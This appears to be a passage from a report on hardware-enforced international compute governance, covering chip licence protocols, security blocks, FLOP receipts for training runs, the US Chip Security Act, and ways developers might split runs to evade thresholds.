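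Another remedy is attestation, in which each chip sends other states a signed statement of the firmware it is running. This would reveal any chip still on version 7. However, a government could claim that some chips had gone missing in transit and install them in a hidden data centre. Operating licences would help, because the other states could refuse to license any chip that had stopped reporting. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for chips that disappear under other kinds of agreement.

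The most ambitious remedy would restrict the signing keys. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and cannot sign two versions with overlapping lifetimes. A, B and C could not then produce the extension after signing version 8. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The safeguard fails if a state holds a second copy of its key outside the device, and any careful government would want a backup.

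### What chips may always do

A lockdown of all AI chips would be so damaging that a threat to impose one might not be credible. The flexHEG reports therefore consider a baseline ruleset, a short list of computations that chips could still run after a licence or firmware version expires. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, since no later vote could remove these uses.

Part of the baseline would cover small clusters. A device would run anything if it could confirm that it belonged to a small group of chips with only a slow connection to the outside. The limit could match the amount of computing criminals could get from ordinary consumer chips anyway, because restricting smaller amounts would achieve little.

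*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses groups of about 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. Such a group can run a finished language model efficiently but cannot usefully join thousands of others in training a large one. The 100,000 chips of the example cluster would form about 780 groups, which could keep answering users' questions while the training run was stopped. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit might hamper models that handle images or video, and that better methods for training over slow connections could defeat it.

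The baseline could also include workloads that authorities have permanently approved, such as running a named model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation. Many data centres that only run finished models could then operate without a licence, and only developers would need to apply. The risk is that a model may turn out to be dangerous years after its approval.

The main technical weakness of a baseline is that it is permanent. Governments could not force owners to install a corrected version, so a loophole discovered later would stay open. Petrie and Aarne also see no simple way to choose the level, because a generous baseline leaves little to govern and a very strict one is hardly better than a lockdown. They expect the idea to be too difficult for early devices.

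### Three hard cases

**A licence expires in the middle of a run.** The company in state A starts its 116-day run with a three-month operating licence, and no renewal comes. On day 90 the run has completed about 7.8 × 10^26 of its 10^27 FLOP. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance. At that speed, the remaining 26 days of work would take about seven years. The company would keep the work already done, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights.

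The approval for the run itself may still be valid, so the states need a rule for resuming. If chips treated the saved weights as the start of a new run, a company could stay under any threshold by stopping and restarting. Petrie and Aarne propose slowing this down by holding unexplained data for months before chips may use it. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 by restarts would take at least 30 months. An honest company would face the same delay unless its checkpoint came with a signed record of the FLOP already used. With that record, the chips could resume the run at once and allow the remaining 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

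**The rules change after approval.** This would be routine. If firmware versions last three months, a 116-day run passes one expiry date and sometimes two; if they last one month, it passes three or four. Each new version would determine whether the approval still holds. The states could exempt runs already under way, which would give developers certainty but prevent the states from acting on new evidence of danger. If the new version cancels earlier approvals, the company could lose months of work through no fault of its own.

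State A could refuse to sign a version that cancels its company's approval. But the old version would still expire unless two other states helped A extend it, so the veto alone would not protect the run. It would be clearer to include in every run approval a sentence on whether it outlasts a change of rules.

**A company fine-tunes an approved model.** Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually with little computation, to give it new skills or behaviour. Suppose the company spends another 10^24 FLOP on the model. If the chips count only the new work, the fine-tuning is far below a threshold of 10^26 and needs no approval, even if it teaches the model something the states would have refused. If they count all the computation that went into the weights, the total is 1.001 × 10^27, slightly above the approved size, and every minor adjustment would need signatures from three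 states. The states could approve a margin for later work, perhaps 10 per cent, and require a new request beyond it.

Counting training computation is not enough on its own. Ansari lists four known loopholes in thresholds based on it: developers can fine-tune a model, train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or spend more computation when they use the model. Once a company copies the weights to ordinary chips, the guarantee processors cannot detect any further work on the model. Petrie and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that such work would add more capability than a tenfold increase in computation would, and they recommend cautious limits on which models may leave the system. Their estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a factor of ten is as large as the gap between the 10^26 threshold and the example run.

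### Approval beforehand or verification afterwards

Many proposals for international agreements don't require advance approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use. Under an agreement that relied on verification alone, the company in state A could switch on its cluster without a foreign signature. If the run broke the limit, the other states would have to detect the violation and respond.

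Scher and Thiergart describe how the detection might work. Data centres would keep records of each training run, including saved weights and training data. Inspectors would repeat short segments of the run in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. They would then add up the verified work and check that the unexplained chip time was too short to hide a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a company might report a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors would have to decide whether the difference was innocent.

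Late verification has a disadvantage, because by then the weights exist and their owner can copy them. Yet Aarne and Petrie think that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than rules enforced by chips. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can abandon the limits the same day, so cheating gains little. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly prepared a way around them could race ahead while its rivals were still trying to unlock their own chips. Aarne and Petrie's conclusion would reverse if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they considered implausible in April 2025.

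A binding commitment is a middle course. State A would lock its own chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, and the chips would produce proof of this for the other states. A could not undo the lock early, but no foreign government would hold a key. To avoid gaps, each state would renew its commitment some time before it expired, and a late renewal would serve as a warning.

Scher and Thiergart also assess advance approval, which they call "workload approval". A verifier approves each workload as complying with the rules, and the chips work only with a valid signature. They rate its feasibility as medium, estimate that it would take two to five years to design and introduce, and warn that the verifier may need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. They also give a medium rating to operating licences on existing chips, which they estimate would take one to three years, although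 the licences would be very unlikely to withstand a hostile state without extra safeguards such as cameras.

"Medium" here means that some innovation is necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve it in a year. In their estimates, Scher and Thiergart assume political determination like that of the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

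They assessed only whether chips could require a verifier's signature, whereas Ansari's lower rating also covers the unsolved problems of sharing the power to sign among several governments.

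## Making chips refuse to run without approval

Because a chip's owner controls everything around it, designers treat everything outside the checking circuit as hostile. An ordinary signature check rejects forged approvals, but the circuit must also reject genuine approvals that the owner has already used.

### The licence protocol

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prevents such reuse with a random number and a counter:

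1. When the power comes on, the checking circuit sets its usage allowance to zero, so the chip cannot compute yet.
2. The circuit generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number for one-time use, and the owner passes it to the key holders.
3. The key holders sign the nonce. The result is the licence.
4. The owner loads the licence. The circuit checks the signature against a public key built into the chip, and checks that the nonce is its current one.
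5. If both checks succeed, the circuit adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. Each operation that the circuit controls subtracts one.
7. At zero, the circuit blocks an essential function of the chip until a new licence arrives.

Petrie does not specify who holds the keys. The table applies the 3-of-5 rule to one circuit, with invented four-digit nonces and licences that each permit 500 operations.

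| Event | Current nonce | Allowance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Power comes on | 4182 | 0 |
| A and C sign 4182 | 4182 | 0 |
| D signs 4182 too | 9057 | 500 |
| The chip performs 300 operations | 9057 | 200 |
| The owner loads the licence for 4182 again | 9057 | 200 |
| The chip performs 200 operations and halts | 9057 | 0 |
| A, C and E sign 9057 | 2630 | 500 |
| The power fails and returns | 7714 | 0 |

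As the last row shows, a power cut wipes out the unused allowance, so a data centre needs new licences before it can resume work.

Random nonces of this length practically never repeat. Petrie considers a million chips with 1,000 checking circuits each, where every circuit receives two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 × 10^12 licences (the paper prints a total ten times higher, which does not affect the argument). The chance that a fresh nonce matches any of them is about 1 in 10^26. An owner could restart every such circuit in the 100,000-chip cluster once a second for five years and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of a match.

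A faulty random number generator is a more realistic danger, because an owner who could force it to repeat earlier numbers could reuse old licences. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness. Alternatively, the circuit could combine its serial number with a running count of the licences it has used. The count must survive a power cut, and storing it would take about 2,000 one-time fuses for daily licences over five years.

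Short licences also let states stop a run quickly. If each licence covers 12 hours of work and the states stop signing on day 40, the example cluster can perform at most another 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Where to put the check

The quickest option is to update the firmware of chips that customers already own, and Petrie published a design for this in 2024. The chip must reject firmware its maker has not signed, block a return to older versions, and have permanent memory the owner cannot alter. Public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 had all three features, so licensing on existing chips looked possible within a year.

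An attacker who targets the firmware has only one check to defeat. Petrie and Aarne note that someone with physical access to the chip can sometimes make it accept altered firmware by disturbing its power supply at the right moment, although some chips have defences against this. The chipmaker can simply sign a new version that omits the licence check. The chipmaker, and any government able to give it orders, could therefore override the five states' 3-of-5 rule.

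A guarantee processor moves the check to a component that outsiders can inspect. It is much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the whole design without revealing trade secrets, and inspectors could compare randomly chosen samples with the published version. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority result, so that a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to allow an unapproved run.

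The processor must sit where the chip cannot bypass it. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the processor. The network card is a promising place because large training runs depend on traffic between chips, and data centres can replace the card without needing a redesigned chip. Building the processor into the AI chip itself would be more secure but take longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, from the day a manufacturer starts work on them.

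A sealed enclosure protects the processor and the AI chip from physical tampering. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if states only want to verify what the chips did in the past. A licence requirement needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Otherwise a government that no longer cared about being caught could open the enclosures and use the chips without a licence. Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive enclosures for small cryptographic devices for decades, but AI chips give off far more heat, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

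Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single checkpoint with thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, spread across the AI chip. Each block runs the whole protocol with its own nonce and allowance, and controls a small but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data. If a block's allowance runs out, its part of the chip stops and the computation goes wrong. An attacker usually needs to succeed only once to break into a computer system, but here would have to succeed thousands of times on every chip without damaging the circuits next to the blocks.

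The signature check takes up most of a block. A compact circuit for elliptic-curve signatures, a widely used type, needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would have at most 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100, and would take up about the same share of its area.

That estimate is for a signature type that a large quantum computer could forge. Petrie therefore wants each chip to contain several kinds of block, some quantum-resistant, but gives no size for a block that checks quantum-resistant signatures. Blocks that share a secret with the key holders would be small enough for tens of thousands to fit in less than 1 per cent of a chip. But they work poorly with a 3-of-5 rule, because anyone who knows a block's secret can issue licences for it. The factory that programmed the secrets could keep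 a copy and license the chips alone.

Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block stores 10,000 secret bits and, for each monthly licence, randomly picks 50 that the licence must reveal. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half of the bits and have to guess about 25 for the next licence. With a one-second delay per guess, trying every combination would take about a year.

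| | Existing firmware | Guarantee processor in an enclosure | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | None | A small processor and a sealed case | A redesigned AI chip |
| Checks per chip | One | One, or a few that vote | Thousands |
| What an attacker must do | Make the chip accept altered firmware | Open the case without setting it off, then defeat the processor | Disable most blocks without damaging the chip |
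| Who can lawfully remove the check | The chipmaker | Whoever may approve firmware updates | Nobody, once the factory has made the chip |
| Can it enforce new rules? | Yes | Yes | No, it can only allow or stop work |

The last two designs would work well together. A guarantee processor could examine what the chip is doing and apply rules that change over time. If someone defeated the processor, the blocks would still stop the chip once the states stopped signing.

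### Two hundred million licences a day

Security blocks need a great many signatures, and Petrie does not discuss who would produce them. At the rates Petrie uses to estimate repeated nonces, with 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day, the example cluster would need

100,000 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 × 10^8 licences a day,

or about 2,300 a second. For the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, the figure would be about 470,000 a second.

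Fast computers could sign at these rates, but each state would have to keep its key constantly connected to a network instead of in an offline HSM. A threshold signature would add to the problem because FROST needs two rounds of messages for every licence. The remedies below are inferences from general cryptographic practice, not parts of a published chip design.

Issuing one licence per block per month would cut the load to about 39 licences a second but could delay a shutdown by up to a month. Petrie suggests that licences last several days, though to give operators time to restore a broken connection rather than to reduce the load.

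Three states could sign a certificate that authorizes one machine to issue licences to the example cluster until 31 March. The chips would check the certificate once and then accept the machine's signatures. Officials would review only one document, and the states could then return their keys to their safes.

The machine then becomes a single point of failure. If it breaks down, the whole cluster stops within hours. If the company in state A steals the machine's key, it can license itself without anyone's approval. The expiry date limits the damage only if the chip can check the date. Petrie's blocks count operations but have no clock, so they would go on accepting a stolen key after it expires. A guarantee processor with a secure clock could enforce the date, so delegation suits that design better.

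Each state could instead run its own licensing machine, and the chips could require licences from any three. A thief would have to break into three machines in different countries, but all of them would be online and signing thousands of times a second.

**One signature for many nonces.** The third remedy is a hash tree, a standard way to commit to a long list with one short number. Suppose there are only four blocks, with nonces N1 to N4. The company's computer hashes N1 and N2 together to get H12, does the same with N3 and N4 to get H34, and then hashes H12 and H34 together. Three states sign this final hash, called the root.

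The third block already stores N3. The company sends it N4, H12 and the signed root. The block hashes N3 with N4, hashes H12 with the result, and checks that the final hash matches the root. If the company had left N3 out of the tree, it could not find values that produce the same root. Each block thus confirms, without a clock, that the signature covers its own fresh nonce.

The cluster's 100 million blocks would need a tree with 27 levels, because 2^27 is about 134 million. Each block would receive 27 hashes, or 864 bytes, along with the signed root. Each state would sign only twice a day, and officials could keep their keys offline between sessions. Each block would need a hashing circuit, which would probably make it larger than Petrie estimated.

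A hash tree also makes it harder to smuggle out model weights. In Petrie's protocol the nonces have to leave the data centre, so a one-way link that only lets licences in is not enough. At 16 bytes each, a full set from the cluster comes to 1.6 gigabytes. A thief could hide stolen weights in that stream, because encrypted data looks like random numbers. The tree's root is only 32 bytes, so an official could type it in by hand.

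The states lose some oversight in return, because they cannot tell from random nonces which chips produced them, or from a root how many nonces it covers. A 27-level tree has room for 34 million more nonces than the cluster needs, enough for 34,000 smuggled chips. The states would therefore need inspectors or a trusted device inside the data centre to count the nonces and confirm which chips produced them. Blocks that restart between signing sessions would also have to wait for the next session, unless the states signed small extra batches.

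Even so, the hash tree is the best of these options for security blocks. It keeps the 3-of-5 rule for every licence and reduces each government's work to a few signatures a day.

### Security against a government that holds the chips

The attacker may be the chips' owner, helped by its government's laboratories, whereas most security products protect an owner from outsiders. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly against a secret private project with a budget of about a billion dollars. The "ambitious" case is a state that openly tries to unlock its chips. In both cases the aim is to stop the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design would not have failed if an attack took weeks per chip.

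Thousands of separate blocks help against attacks that work on one circuit at a time, but not against a flaw that all the blocks share. A state that takes part in chip design or manufacture could add a hidden bypass to every chip, and a mathematical weakness in the signature method would let an attacker unlock all the blocks that use it. Petrie proposes mixing different kinds of block and having auditors take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. These precautions are reasonable, but the paper only analyses a design and reports no tests on a manufactured chip.

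Official security ratings show how far current AI chips are from this standard. The US government's FIPS 140 scheme rates cryptographic devices from level 1 to level 4. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces, while level 4 requires a device to detect a break-in from any direction and erase its secrets. Nvidia's H100 holds a level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a page by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices at level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne could not tell how well any of the four would withstand an attack by a state.

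Software-based verification relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that shield programs and data even from the machine's operator and produce attestations of the software they are running. Two results from autumn 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to the machine can defeat this protection at little cost. In *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including keys that sign attestations. The keys also let them produce false evidence that Nvidia chips were running in protected mode. *Battering RAM*, by a Belgian and British team, defeated protections on an earlier generation of servers with a device that cost about $50.

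Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, but the five states would normally have physical access to their chips. State A could send its partners validly signed reports that its chips were running approved software while they ran something else. Security blocks that check public-key signatures are less exposed to this danger because they contain no secret key to steal.

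O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) came to a similar view in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, after a workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They support research on offline licensing, their term for licences that a chip can check without an internet connection. But they list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that still need work.

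Attestation also has to cover many chips at once to be useful for large training runs. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend the protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips. The example cluster would fill nearly 1,400 of these racks, so states would still need a way to combine the racks' separate attestations into reliable evidence about one run.

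### Prototypes and products

The flexHEG project has built a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption in detail, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. The prototype tests a guarantee processor's ability to monitor a chip, but not its ability to withhold permission when the chip's owner is trying to break the processor.

Commercial products have gone further in tracking chips than in locking them. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software verifies the identity and location of AI chips and uses cryptography to check their integrity. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had just announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Such a system can already handle as many chips as the example cluster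 contains.

Turning such a tool into a licensing system would require Nvidia to reverse its position. In August 2025 the company said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that such features would give hackers a way in. When it presented its tracking service that December, it again stressed that there was no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

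The objection has some force, because anyone who could destroy or block the signing keys could shut down every chip that depended on them. Petrie accepts this risk and recommends backup keys in several countries and emergency routes for delivering licences, such as satellite links. However, a licence check is not a secret backdoor if its design is public, and a permission that expires does not let anyone send commands to the chip.

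### US chip-security legislation

The United States is close to requiring a security mechanism on exported AI chips, mainly because of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to make such diversion detectable. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location would both count. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that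 owners could move chips around before an inspection if they knew when it was coming.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

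Support in Congress grew in November after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that lawmakers pressed for at least four bills on chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of these measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

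Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed to add three of the bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would not stop any chip from running without a licence. The March version applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not cover the largest American clusters. The Act could still help the multi-state proposal indirectly, by paying for reliable chip identities and giving regulators experience with them. But companies could comply through inspections alone, without changing the chips.

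Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, could make a shared system harder to build. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that it would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. If American companies built a licence check into their newest chips, most of China's would then lack it, unless Chinese manufacturers agreed to add their own. Chow (2026) reported in July that Beijing had already denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains.

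## Tying an approval to one training run and its size

Once the signatures are valid, a guarantee processor must still establish that the computation on its chip is the one the states approved. An AI chip multiplies tables of numbers on instruction, and its work is much the same whether the model is large, small or already trained. A training run involves thousands of chips working together over months, so most of the evidence of one is in the traffic between chips.

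Petrie and Aarne therefore work backwards from a given set of weights and define the run as all the computation that could have influenced them. Their method for measuring that computation is an untested sketch, but it is the most detailed one available.

### Counting FLOP from chip to chip

1. Each chip powers down long enough to lose the data in its memory. When it restarts, its guarantee processor picks a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
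2. The processor counts the operations its chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole log, which lists every session that has contributed so far and the count for each.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If it already lists a session, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, the processor signs the log, which then serves as a receipt for the finished weights.

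The table follows two chips that pass a result back and forth.

| Event | Chip 1's log | Chip 2's log |
|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 performs 2,000 operations | Chip 1: 2,000 | Chip 2: 0 |
| Chip 1 sends its result to chip 2 | Chip 1: 2,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 0 |
| Chip 2 performs 1,000 operations | Chip 1: 2,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |
| Chip 2 sends its result back | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 | Chip 1: 2,000; chip 2: 1,000 |

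Both logs now add up to 3,000, the correct total. If the chips kept only a running total, chip 2 would send back 3,000 and chip 1 would add it to its own 2,000, giving 5,000.

Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for the 100,000-chip cluster would be under 3 megabytes, compared with the gigabytes that chips already exchange. A chip's information about the others is always slightly out of date, but the whole cluster does only 0.0006 per cent of a 10^27 FLOP run in one minute.

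The count tends to be too high, because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart. If the company had used the cluster to answer users' questions before training, that work would appear on the receipt too. The method also assumes that the processor can count its own chip's operations accurately. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, the code it executes or its power consumption for this.

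A company could try to bring in half-trained weights disguised as training data. The processor therefore hashes all incoming data and records the amount. An auditor can later vouch for the data that matches a hash, or the data can be held for the months-long delay described earlier. Small unexplained amounts may pass, but the log keeps a running total of them.

A FLOP log records the size of a computation but not its purpose. To verify the purpose, Petrie and Aarne consider having developers declare every operation. The processor would check these declarations by repeating a random sample of the operations. They estimate that each chip would generate 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. The example cluster would produce a gigabyte per second, or 10 petabytes over 116 days, so the devices would have to check and summarise the declarations during the run.

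### Fixing the chips and the code

Petrie and Aarne use encryption to keep unapproved chips out of a cluster. The developer declares which chips will send data to which others. Each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority and receives an approval certificate and the public keys of the permitted recipients. It then generates a random key to encrypt everything its chip sends and shares that key only with those recipients, so chips outside the group cannot read the traffic.

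Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fastest links of an H100 would take work equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Because each chip uses the same key for all its recipients, an attacker who broke open one device could read, and perhaps forge, the traffic of every chip that sends data to it.

The approval can identify the training code by its hash, but someone must also establish that the chips ran that code. Repeating the run would not prove this, since the same code and data can produce different weights each time. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a proof of concept that keeps a signed record instead. It uses a trusted platform module, a security component found in most servers, to record hashes of the software as the machine starts. The module then ties the code and training data to the finished weights. The system covered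 only fine-tuning, ran on a single cloud service and had not undergone an outside audit. It is evidence that such records are possible, but not that they would withstand a hostile owner.

Developers often fix bugs and adjust settings during a long run, and each change alters the hash. If every fix needed three governments' signatures, the cluster would sit idle much of the time. The states could require a new approval only for major changes, such as different training data or a larger model, and let the company log routine ones.

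### The fields of an approval

No published design specifies the complete contents of a run approval. The closest is Petrie and Aarne's certificate, which lists the permitted chips and can include limits on time and bandwidth. The six fields below combine this certificate with the licence protocol and the hashes.

| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A unique name, repeated in every receipt and checkpoint | Training several models under one approval |
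| Chip set | The permitted chips and how many may work at once | Adding chips or passing the approval to another company |
| FLOP ceiling | The maximum total, including work inherited from earlier models | Continuing a small approved run until it becomes a large one |
| Code hash | The hash of the code, configuration and list of training data | Describing one project and carrying out another |
| Expiry | The last date on which the approval is valid | Saving an approval until circumstances have changed |
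| Nonce | A fresh random number from the cluster | Loading the same approval a second time |

The cluster should use the nonce only once, at the start of the run, because hardware fails too often to require a new approval for each restart. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's record of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At that rate, the example cluster would have a failure every half hour, so approving each restart would require the governments to sign 48 times a day. Restarted chips could instead rejoin by presenting the run identifier and the latest signed log, and the chip set could include spares.

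The identifier also closes a loophole in the FLOP ceiling. Suppose the company saves a checkpoint at 9 × 10^26 FLOP and trains ten different models from it, using another 10^26 FLOP for each. Each model's receipt shows 10^27, the approved limit, but the chips have performed 1.9 × 10^27 in total. The states would notice the excess if all receipts with the same identifier had to go to one registry.

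A theft in April 2026 shows why approvals need an expiry date. Hackers took about $280 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency platform. They had duped members of its security council into approving transactions that would take place weeks later, according to Fortune's *latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026). The security company BlockSec found that two of the council's five signers had signed in advance, and that the hackers held the approvals until a suitable moment. A short expiry period would have made the approvals worthless before the hackers used them.

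### Runs split into parts or spread over sites

A developer that expects a refusal might try to keep each piece of its run below the threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish three ways to do this. The developer can train in stages, passing the unfinished weights from one cloud account to the next. It can train in several places at once and combine the results from time to time. Or it can disguise the training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

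On chips that have guarantee processors, FLOP receipts deal fairly well with the first two problems. Weights and updates arrive with their logs attached, so the FLOP total keeps accumulating across accounts and sites. Any that arrive without a log count as unexplained data and are held.

Petrie and Aarne thought that this delay might need to last only a few seconds to hinder training across several sites. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes a run across several continents in which the sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A few seconds would hardly slow such a run, so the delay would have to last at least hours, or the device would have to limit the total amount of unexplained data.

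Companies have good commercial reasons to spread training over several sites, mainly the difficulty of getting enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google's Gemma models averaged 64.1 per cent in tests when trained with this method, against 64.4 per cent with conventional training. The chip set in an approval therefore has to be able to cover several sites.

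The largest models trained over ordinary internet connections had used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). These training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. Epoch AI still doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to assemble enough chips.

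A more serious problem for the five states is a determined developer with many chips that lack guarantee processors. Rahman simulated a developer who hides such chips at many small sites. The cost rises from tens of millions of dollars for a run of 10^25 FLOP to several billion for one of 10^26. A model trained this way with 10^26 FLOP would be only about as good as one trained under normal conditions with 2 × 10^25. These results are extrapolations, since the largest real run of this kind used about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

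Secretly evading a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would thus be expensive, though a rich state could afford it, while many companies could afford to evade a threshold of 10^25. This complicates the most obvious response to splitting, which is to lower the threshold until even the pieces need approval. The superintelligence treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

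Low thresholds also make compute accounting, the inspectors' tally of chip time described earlier, harder. The example cluster needs 11.6 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, so with a threshold of that size inspectors could leave almost a tenth of a 116-day period unexplained. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster can perform in less than three hours, they would have to account for 99.9 per cent of the period.

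Other replies concern the hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster, so that owners must also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory. MIRI estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of secret training at the frontier and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the operation. Rahman also favours chip registries and whistleblower rewards, but considers internet speed limits and traffic monitoring too easy to evade.

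Seferis and Fist would look for split runs in the records of cloud companies. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that providers verify their customers' identities and share data on large jobs. They aim to delay an evader by three years or more, by which time the frontier would have advanced. The approach suits companies that rent their chips, but a government that owns its data centres has no provider to report it.

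MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes work by Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that uses routine measurements from AI chips to tell disguised training from other workloads.

Milton Mueller, the strongest sceptic Ansari cites, regards AI computing as simply distributed computing and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. This objection is too strong for runs of 10^27 FLOP, since the costs Rahman gives reach billions at a tenth of that size, but it becomes more persuasive as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. They cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres of only 15 per cent.

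### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning fits the receipt system reasonably well. The original model's receipt stays with its weights, the new computation is added to the original amount, and the states can set the kind of margin discussed earlier. MIRI's treaty would give fine-tuning a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for other training.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's outputs, is harder to classify. If the text passes directly between chips with guarantee processors, the small model inherits the large one's entire log. A single page written by a 10^27 FLOP model would put any model trained on it over the threshold. If the text first passes through an ordinary computer, the log is lost and the text counts as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor confirm that such data came from humans, which is difficult now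 that so much text comes from AI. The states could count only the computation spent on writing the text, but the small model's receipt would greatly understate what it had learned from the large one.

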